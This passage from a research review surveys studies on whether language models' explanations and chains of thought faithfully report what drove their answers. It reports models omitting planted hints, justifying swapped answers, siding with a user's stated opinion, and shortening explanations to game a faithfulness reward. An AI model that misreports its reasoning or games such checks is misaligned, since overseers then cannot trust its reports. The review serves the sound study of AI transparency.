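The scores varied widely and did not rise steadily with model size. These are the averages for correct answers:

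| Model | News articles | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 94.8% |

This comes closer to testing the explanation's content, but it checks only the reasons the explanation gives. If chest pain slightly influenced the model's answer about the heart patient and age decided it, an explanation that named only chest pain would score 100%. The method also assumes that a single direction represents each concept, and that subtracting it leaves everything else intact.

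### Controls for internal tests

Changing an activation may disturb an output regardless of what the change represents. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) examined this problem while investigating whether post-hoc explanations reuse the cause of the answer. The prompts included a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised three models' rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert. The omission doesn't show whether the cue influenced how the model produced the explanation.

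Eftekharizadeh argues that each kind of internal evidence needs its own control:

- If a few components of the network seem responsible for an effect, the researcher should compare them with components that are equally important for writing text in general.
- If copying an activation changes the explanation, an activation from a run with a different cue should change it differently.
- If a direction in the activations seems to represent the cue, the researcher should fit another direction in the same way after scrambling the cue labels.

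In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the cue almost perfectly. Editing the activations along it affected the explanation more than editing along a random direction with matching geometry. But the last control, a direction fitted to scrambled labels that contained no information about the actual cue, produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so comparing only with the random direction would have made the result look more convincing than it was.

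None of the methods passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, so the cause is uncertain. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanations' use of the cue is "not established", since the cue could still have influenced them by a route the experiments did not test.

### Testing the tests

Faithfulness metrics are hard to test without known correct answers, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, construct cases where the faithful explanation is known. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one copy of a model the false information that she is a researcher and another copy that she is a lawyer. In the main experiments, they put this information in the prompt. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is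 then a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer, and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is an unfaithful one.

The researchers generate both explanations from the planted facts and apply a faithfulness test to each. The test succeeds if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

D = number of pairs with F(faithful) > F(unfaithful) / number of pairs

Random scores would give a D of 0.5. The other tasks involved analogies, counting objects in a category and questions with several steps. These are the results for tests of post-hoc explanations, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B:

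| Task | CC-SHAP | Predicting the answer | Inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0 / 0 |
| Analogies | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0 / 0 |
| Counting objects | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0 / 0 |
| Several steps | 0.475 / 0.560 | 0.005 / 0.020 | 0 / 0 |

A score near zero shows that a test could not pick out the faithful explanation, but the test may not have rated the unfaithful one higher, because a tie also counts as a failure. Two explanations will often tie because the inserted-word test gives only a pass or a fail, and the prediction test has almost as few possible scores. When Zaman and Srivastava compared pass-or-fail and continuous versions of four tests for chains of thought, the continuous versions always did better, in one case scoring 0.824 instead of 0.008.

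CC-SHAP did distinguish between the explanations, but mostly not much better than chance. Its one high score, 0.898 for Gemma on analogies, is hard to trust because the supposedly correct answers for that task may be wrong. To check that the planted facts had taken effect, the researchers measured which explanation was more probable under the altered model. The faithful explanation was more probable nearly always on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies.

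The check also reveals a weakness in the procedure. On the fact-checking task, a "test" that chose the less surprising explanation would score close to 1 without examining how the model reached its answer. A good score could therefore mean only that a test favours statements that match what the model has just read.

On multi-step questions, no test beat chance by a statistically significant margin, including the tests for chains of thought. Results for the four tests tried on models with up to 72 billion parameters did not improve consistently with model size. Bhan and colleagues later used a version of the procedure to evaluate their own method, which beat the inserted-word test and a comparison of attributions in six of nine settings.

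### Training for one test

Another way to find out whether two tests measure the same thing is to train a model on one and see whether its score on the other improves. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a procedure called FaithMATE in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They had three small models write several chains of thought for each question, scored the chains on one test, and trained the models towards the highest-scoring ones. Some versions also trained the models to avoid the lowest-scoring ones.

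In four of the tests, researchers alter the chain of thought and measure the effect on the answer. They cut the text short, insert a mistake into it, replace it with meaningless symbols, or reword it. If the model relies on the text, the first three changes should make its original answer less likely, and rewording should leave the answer the same.

Training on one of these tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests had nothing in common, about 36 of the 72 should improve by chance. The tests overlap, but one can't replace another. Training on inserted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it taught models to react to changes in the text, including harmless ones.

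In one case, training Llama 3.1 8B on inserted mistakes raised its score on the inserted-mistakes test from 0.097 to 0.191. Its score for shortened texts went from 0.121 to 0.119, and its rewording score, which is ideally zero, went from −0.022 to −0.038. Anyone who looked only at the first score would conclude that the model's reasoning had become much more faithful.

In a fifth test, researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step of its reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Training on this test improved scores on the others in 47 of 55 cases. This makes it a better training target but doesn't show that it measures faithfulness correctly.

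These results don't carry over directly to post-hoc explanations, because shortening or rewording a text can't change an answer the model has already given. If a model is trained on one post-hoc test, such as Phi-CCT, the results are still a reason to check it on others. Sun, whose thesis includes the FaithMATE study, concludes that no single metric is sufficient for all tasks.

### What a single score supports

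If a hospital's heart model got a Causal Faithfulness score of 0.5, it would mean that, for the replacements tried, the activations that restored the answer partly matched those that restored the explanation. It wouldn't show that half of the explanations are faithful, or that the explanation of a particular patient's result is faithful. If the model instead scored 90% when researchers erased the concepts its explanations name, it would mean that most of the stated reasons influenced the answers, but the explanations could still omit the main reason.

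An explanation that fails the inserted-word test left out a real influence, which researchers can establish without looking inside the network. A failed internal test supports a weaker conclusion, because the researcher may have examined the wrong layer or looked for a concept in a form that the model doesn't use.

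## Whether models know their own reasons, and training them to report them

### People explaining their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their own choices much as an outsider would, by thinking of a likely reason instead of observing the real one. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose a pair more often the further right it lay, with 12% picking the leftmost pair and 17%, 31% and 40% picking the next three. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

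Another experiment compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Students read a job applicant's file and rated her on several traits, including intelligence. The researchers varied facts in the file, such as whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, to measure how much each one changed the ratings. The students then reported how much each fact had influenced them, and outsiders who had not read the file guessed how much it would influence someone. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. Both were right about intelligence and mostly wrong about the other traits, so making the judgment seemed to have given the students no extra information about its causes.

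In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) objected that nobody could have met this standard, because each student saw only one version of the file and could not know how ratings differed between versions. The matching answers also don't prove that both groups reached them in the same way. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) add that position may have affected the shoppers only indirectly. Someone who compares stockings from left to right and slightly favours the latest pair would choose the last one because it seemed better, and would be accurate in saying so. The same problem arises when an inserted word changes how a model weighs the rest of its input.

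In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had people explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photos of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photo and asked for reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photo instead. People noticed immediately in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when the researchers also counted suspicions reported afterwards. When they noticed nothing, they explained the choice as usual. One person mentioned liking earrings, though the woman originally chosen wore none. Raters found these explanations about as specific and confident as explanations of real choices.

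This effect, known as choice blindness, may reflect poor memory more than poor self-knowledge. People had little at stake in the choice, and those who had forgotten the first face could only describe the one in their hands. A language model is in a similar position if someone edits its answer in the conversation and then asks for its reasons. Chen and colleagues asked a model to justify the answer it had rejected. It did so, and only its replies to follow-up questions showed that the explanation was wrong.

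### Comparing a model with an outsider

Researchers can control such comparisons better with models than with people. They can rerun a model on the same input with one fact changed, which answers Smith and Miller's objection. They can also train a second model on the first one's behaviour. If the first model still describes itself better than the second model describes it, the first may have privileged access.

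In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied this test to models' predictions of their own behaviour. They asked models questions about a given prompt, such as "What would be the second character of your response?", and checked the answers by running the prompt in a separate conversation. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on as many examples of that behaviour, and compared how well they predicted it on new sets of prompts.

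Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. General ability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

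In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's responses. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models compute the response they would give and then extract the property they are asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

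Predicting a response is different from knowing the reason for it, though. The task closest to explanation was to predict whether a user asking "Are you sure?" would make a model change its answer. Llama's advantage in predicting itself disappeared on this task. It was 74.5% accurate about itself, while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate about Llama.

A model can also explain its own decisions better than an outsider can merely because the two have different general knowledge. Suppose a model learned in training that chest pain is the main sign of heart disease. It will tend to base its decisions on chest pain and to cite chest pain as the reason, even without access to how it made a particular decision. A model that learned to emphasise age would explain the first model's decisions less well. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*,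 therefore took the similarity between models into account. They asked models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the replies with the probabilities that the same models and others assigned to the text. Similarity largely explained why a model's replies matched its own probabilities better than those of other models. Unlike Binder and colleagues' models, these were not trained to predict their own behaviour, so both results can be right.

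### Swapping explanations between models

Mayne and colleagues applied the matching test to explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and then had observers predict the first model's answers to similar cases. The observers came from neither family. The scores are NSG, the share of the observers' errors that an explanation removes, averaged over three models per family:

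| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Advantage in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |

The advantage is consistent and unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. An outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own. In Mayne and colleagues' main experiment, observers without an explanation got about 28 in 100 predictions wrong. At that rate, replacing an outsider's explanation with the model's own would correct only about one more prediction in 100.

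Some of this advantage may come from the model's written reasoning rather than access to its internal states. All the families except Gemma 3 can write hidden reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning is still in context when the model explains its answer, the model can summarise the reasoning, while the outsider sees only the question and answer. Mayne and colleagues point to Gemma 3 as evidence that an advantage remains without hidden reasoning, but Gemma 3's advantage was the smallest.

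Even Gemma's result is inconclusive for post-hoc explanations, because the study pooled them with explanations written before the answer. Song and colleagues' objection also applies, because the outside models came from different families and probably gave weight to different symptoms or job titles. A comparison with a nearly identical model, using only explanations written after the answer, would give stronger evidence.

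### Reporting instilled preferences

If a model's views are the same as everyone else's, an accurate self-report may be a lucky guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one five weights between −100 and 100. Macbeth might dislike high ceilings and care little about natural light. Each decision-maker chose the option with the higher score

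Σᵢ ωᵢoᵢ

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, put on a common scale, and ωᵢ is the weight. The models learned from 50 choices per decision-maker and never saw the weights.

The researchers then used 50 new choices per decision-maker to estimate how heavily the models actually weighted each attribute. These estimated weights correlated strongly with the intended ones (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model). In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only the weight they gave each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' reports correlated with the same estimated weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both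 choices and reports.

Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people, about 0.80. GPT-4o's reports now accounted for about 55% of the variation in its actual weights, up from about 29%.

Training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This result is more useful, because most of what people want to know about a model was not instilled by an experimenter. It is also harder to interpret, because one could guess many of these preferences by common sense, and the study did not test whether an outsider could have reported them as well as the models did.

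The reports describe how a model tends to choose, so they resemble global explanations more than explanations of the answer for a particular patient. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices might have taught the models, as a side effect, to state matching weights.

### Learning from experiments on the model

The e-SNLI generator learned from reasons that people wrote. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, kept much the same loss but took the target texts from experiments on the model under study:

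L = −E_q[ log p_explainer(T(M, q) | q) ]

Here q is a question about the model M, and T(M, q) is the answer that an experiment gives. If q asks how M would answer a multiple-choice question without the hint at the end, the researchers remove the hint, run M again and record its answer. The explainer learns to predict that answer without running the experiment. A second kind of question asks how M's output would change if researchers replaced one of its activations.

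These are the shares of questions about Qwen3-8B that each explainer answered exactly right:

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made the largest difference. Before training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers did change.

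The trained Qwen's lead over Llama on hints contrasts with Binder and colleagues' result for "Are you sure?", possibly because Li and colleagues' explainers also had to name the new answer. Qwen could do this by ignoring the hint and answering the question again, which Llama could not do on Qwen's behalf. This would give Qwen an advantage in predicting its answer to another input, not in identifying what caused the answer it gave.

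A third task shows that other models can share a model's advantage in explaining itself. The explainers described what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model graded the descriptions out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, but the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers first trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations. Having similar activations therefore seems to matter more than being the same model, which supports Song and colleagues' objection to comparisons between unrelated models.

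### Rewarding the mention of what mattered

Li and colleagues' models filled in a prediction about a change that the question had already pointed out. Someone who asks why the heart patient got his result wants the model to select the relevant factors itself. Cheah and colleagues trained for this on post-hoc explanations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Applied to the patient, their method works as follows:

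1. Record the model's answer to the original profile, then insert a word such as "anxious" or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and record the new answer. The change is influential (I = 1) if the answers differ, and otherwise not (I = 0).
2. In a new conversation, show the model the altered profile with its answer, and have it write 16 explanations.
3. Check whether each explanation mentions the inserted text (M = 1) or not (M = 0).
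4. Give a reward of 1 if M = I and 0 otherwise.
5. Make explanations that scored above the average of their group more probable, and those below it less probable.

The researchers balanced the data so that half of the changes were influential. A model that always or never mentioned the change would therefore receive an average reward of only 0.5.

For the inserted hints, Phi-CCT (the correlation between whether a change influenced the prediction and whether the explanation mentioned it) rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. For random words, it rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If the data are balanced and both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.664 means that about 83% of the explanations correctly mentioned or omitted the change. Scores reached 0.691 on datasets the models had not trained on.

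The gains transferred poorly between kinds of change. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints, or about 59% correct decisions. Training it on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen's gains did not transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues see Llama's 0.178 as a sign that it had partly learned a general rule for when to disclose an influence. But a model that had fully learned to consult its decision and report what mattered shouldn't need separate training for each kind of influence.

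Detecting an influence and disclosing it were also separate skills. The researchers trained other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted text had changed their answer. These copies became much more accurate at answering that question, but their free-text explanations still failed to mention the influences. The paper reports identical hint scores (0.664 and 0.607) for this training and the reward-based training, so one pair may be a copying error.

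The researchers checked whether the models had learned to exploit the reward by copying from the prompt or shortening their explanations. Copying did not increase significantly, but explanations did become shorter, especially when the models mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name an irrelevant word by accident. They can also earn the full reward while leaving out the reasons for the answer, because the reward considers only the inserted text. For example, if the model based its answer on the patient's age and the inserted word "anxious" made no difference, the explanation "The ST segment is flat" would earn a reward of 1.

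Another reason for caution is that Cheah and colleagues did not test whether an outsider could learn which insertions tend to change the model's answers. They also determined the insertions' influence before training and did not update it, although training may have changed how the models decided. The models might therefore have learned to explain how they decided before training, and the researchers warn that part of the gain may come from the models' decisions shifting towards the old labels.

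### Explanations that follow a changing model

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used outdated labels to test whether a model's explanations imitate its training labels or depend on its own behaviour. Suppose the original heart model changed its answer because of a doctor's hint, so its training label is "My answer would change without the hint." During training, the model stops following the hint. If it imitates its labels, it will still give the old explanation, but if its explanations depend on its own behaviour, it should now predict no change.

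The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this loss, where M₀ is the original model and M the one in training:

L = E[ −log p_M(e | q) ] + λ · E[ D_KL( p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x) ) ]

The first term trains the model to give the original model's explanation e in reply to a question q, such as how the answer would change without the hint. The second term penalizes differences between its answers y to ordinary inputs x and the original model's answers. The penalty reduced changes in behaviour but did not prevent them, so in some cases the original and trained models should give different explanations.

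In those cases, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour rather than its labels 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgments that might depend on whether the user or someone else had done the act, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the current behaviour.

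This is strong evidence against plain imitation, and other results support the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented things but not to explain those answers, and its explanations were still 90.5% accurate. They also replaced all of Qwen's labels with labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations became less accurate, falling from 88% to 69%, but still matched its own behaviour best.

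The researchers then looked for a mechanism shared by the answer and the explanation. They copied activations from one exam question to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Across layers and positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because both depend on the same question, but the correlation was only 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty, which was given the same questions.

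Guo and colleagues think the effect depends mainly on the labels agreeing closely enough with the model's behaviour throughout training. When they added random errors to the labels, the effect appeared only if at least about 70% of the labels were correct. But an experiment with different learning rates did not fit this explanation, so other factors probably matter too.

The explanations had a fixed form, and each model learned about only one kind of cue. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, a model could succeed by working out how it would answer the altered input. The resulting explanation would accurately describe what the model would do, which is useful to a doctor who suspects that a hint mattered. But the model might still not mention, unless asked, that the patient's age determined the result.

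### Training for a reader's predictions

A broader approach rewards any text that helps a reader predict the model. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) does this, though for reasoning written before the answer. A second language model received the reasoning and answer and had to predict the first model's answer to a related input. Reasoning that led to a correct prediction became a positive example, and when the prediction was wrong, the first model tried to rewrite its reasoning until the second model predicted correctly. Training then raised the probability of the successful texts and lowered that of the failed ones.

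For planted cues, the reader had to predict the answer without the cue. Hase and Potts scored it with

G-mean = √( recall · (1 − false alarm rate) )

Recall is the share of influential cues that the reader detected, and the false alarm rate is the share of other cues that the reader wrongly flagged as influential. If the reasoning listed every cue as influential, the G-mean would be zero. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, training raised recall for the open model gpt-oss-120b from 12% to 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. Across four datasets, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points.

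In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last donut was wrong and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The trained model first argues that it was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and sides with her. Before training, the model's reasoning didn't mention her opinion. The trained model's admission is useful to a reader, but because it comes before the answer, writing it could also lead the model to follow the user, which would make the admission true.

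The rewriting instructions asked for an explicit statement that the cue had influenced the model, but the low false alarm rate and the large gains on cues not seen in training are evidence that the model learned more than a stock phrase. However, training hardly helped with cues against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect. For these, the G-mean of a large Qwen model rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

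The gains were also much smaller, about 2 points of accuracy, on ordinary related questions with no planted cue. To separate better explanations from more predictable behaviour on these questions, Hase and Potts gave a second reader the original answer but not the reasoning. On two of the four datasets, this reader improved as well, and the reasoning added no more than before. The model had become easier to predict, which would look like greater faithfulness if one measured only the first reader's accuracy. On the other two datasets, the benefit of the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points and from 1.5 to 3 points.

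Hase and Potts trained separate models for planted cues and ordinary questions, and found no transfer between the two. As in Cheah and colleagues' study, models learned to report the kinds of influence they were trained on and, to some extent, similar ones. Developers can't rely on this training to produce honest reports about unexpected influences.

### Accurate reports from the wrong source

A model can pass every behavioural check even if its report isn't based on its decision. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a report faithful if it is accurate and grounded if it also arises from the process it describes. They looked for the difference between faithful and grounded reports inside models trained on random preferences like Macbeth's.

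Qwen3-32B was trained only on choices, not on reports. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose just as well but did not learn to report accurately.

Where the preferences sit in the network seems to affect how accurately a model reports them. They sat five or six layers earlier in the accurate model than in the inaccurate one. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports were markedly more accurate than when they trained later layers too. This fits the idea that a network can put a decision into words only if enough layers remain after the decision forms.

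To test for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues added a small set of new weights to each version of the 32-billion-parameter model, trained them on one new decision-maker, and estimated how much each part of those weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. They repeated this for 32 decision-makers. The average similarity between the contributions to choices and to reports was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the behaviour.

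Researchers can run this test without reading the reports, so it might eventually help with claims they cannot check. For now, it distinguishes groups of models better than individual models, because the groups' scores overlap. Some models reported their preferences accurately even though their choices and reports relied on largely different parts of the model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model may be a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but does not come from the process it describes.

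## Explaining after the answer and reasoning before it

A chain of thought can have the opposite fault to a "correct confabulator". It can help produce the answer and still mislead readers about where the answer came from. Suppose the heart patient's profile includes a note that a professor suspects heart disease. Before answering, the model writes "The ST segment is flat, which suggests poor blood supply" and then concludes "heart disease". If a researcher edits that sentence to say that the ST segment is normal, the answer changes, so the answer depends on the text. But the model may have stressed the ST segment because of the professor's note, which does not appear in the text.

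If the model had written the same sentence after answering, editing it could not have changed anything. For a chain of thought, researchers can therefore ask whether the answer depends on the text and also whether the text reports what the answer depended on. For a post-hoc explanation, they can only ask about the report. Siegel and colleagues use the term explanatory faithfulness for a text that reflects how the model decided. Causal faithfulness adds the requirement that the answer depends on the text, which is possible only if the text comes first. (Yeo and colleagues' score of the same name measures something else.)

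Developers also train the two kinds of text for different purposes. Chain-of-thought prompting was introduced mainly to improve performance, as Sun notes, and developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. This reward favours text that helps the model reach the answer, whether or not the text shows a reader how the model reached it. The text may not even need to make sense. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped models solve problems they had previously failed, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning.

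Post-hoc explainers have learned to imitate human reasons, as in e-SNLI, or to pass a faithfulness test, as in the work of Cheah and colleagues. Cheah and colleagues point out that a faithfulness test has no fixed set of correct answers, because a word that changes one model's answer may not change another's. They also criticise MARIO, a method that rewards a text for leading an outside judge to the correct answer. Under that reward, a persuasive argument could score higher than an honest statement that the model had followed a bias.

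### Reasoning that changes nothing

A chain of thought can influence the answer, but often it doesn't. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what was left. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

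One question stated that 30% of an invented population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, even though the figure in the question was still 24%.

The last two columns of this table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the points at which the researchers cut or altered the text:

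| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing out the full reasoning first, instead of answering immediately, changed more than 60% of the algebra answers but less than 10% of the answers on three sets of school science questions. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Larger models relied on the reasoning less on most tasks, perhaps because they could answer without it.

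Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" if the conclusion was already settled when the model wrote the reasoning. This is a third meaning of the word, since such reasoning still comes before the answer in the output. They add that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

The way a model reasons also affects how much its answer depends on that reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models split a question into smaller ones and answered those first. Shortening or corrupting the smaller questions and answers changed the final answer more often than doing the same to an ordinary chain of thought.

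Researchers disagree about how to classify these tests. Siegel and colleagues list Lanham's study under causal faithfulness, while Cheah and colleagues, including Siegel, list it under explanatory faithfulness. Cutting the reasoning shows only whether the answer depends on it. The reasoning about the ST segment would pass such a test even though it omits the professor's note.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

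Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside the network before the reasoning began. They used five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models and four kinds of yes/no question. For each question, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and computed a direction:

w = average activation before a final "yes" − average activation before a final "no"

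They then measured how closely the activations for new questions pointed along w. The AUC is the chance that a random question the model went on to answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it answered "no", so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also took correct answers and replaced the reasoning before them, either with an ellipsis or with a misleading version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

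| Question | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

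On the first two tasks, the final answer was almost fully predictable before the model wrote any reasoning. It was hardest to predict on the logic task, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most. But removing the reasoning seldom changed the answers on the logic task either, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model had it from the start. The model could also work the answer out at the end, without using the text.

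The anachronism results show that a model's early answer can still change. The models rarely needed their reasoning on this task, but when given a misleading version of that reasoning, they followed it more than half the time.

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activation at every token after the prompt:

x → x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Pushing the model this way often reversed its answer, and did so more often than pushing it along a perpendicular direction of the same length. In one case, the model generated the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In another, it wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

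Such clear examples were a minority. In a sample of 200 reversed answers, a language model classified 47 as having false premises that supported the conclusion and 40 as having true premises that didn't. Another 108 had false premises that didn't support the conclusion, which could mean that the intervention had damaged the tested model's reasoning in general.

The intervention also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly, without altering any earlier commitment. The researchers acknowledge that w may represent a general concept such as "implausible" instead of the answer itself.

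The answers of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model trained to reason, were less predictable in advance, except on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that such models work out most answers during the reasoning. The evidence that models choose an answer before reasoning therefore comes mainly from small models without this training.

### Justifications after hidden reasoning

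Many chatbots now write a long reasoning trace that users cannot see in full, followed by a short visible reply. Suppose the heart model's hidden trace ends with the answer "heart disease", and its visible reply is "The ST segment is flat and the patient has chest pain. The answer is heart disease." The visible reasons come before the visible answer and look like a chain of thought, but the model may have settled on the answer before writing them. A researcher could test this by keeping the hidden trace fixed, editing the visible reasons and checking whether the answer changes, but a user who sees only the reply can't.

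The model can read the trace while writing the visible reasons, so they have a better source than an ordinary post-hoc explanation. But the model may still leave out the patient's age when the trace discusses it at length, or accurately summarise a trace that never mentioned the professor's note. Checking the reply therefore requires comparing the visible reasons with the trace and testing whether the trace reports what decided the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, so even a perfect summary would have omitted the planted answer as often as the traces did.

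### What an observer learns from each text

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth also tested chains of thought. These are the percentage-point gains in exact matches when two observers predicted Llama 3 8B's answers to further questions about the same passages:

| What the observer read | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| The highest-scoring sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 3.9 |
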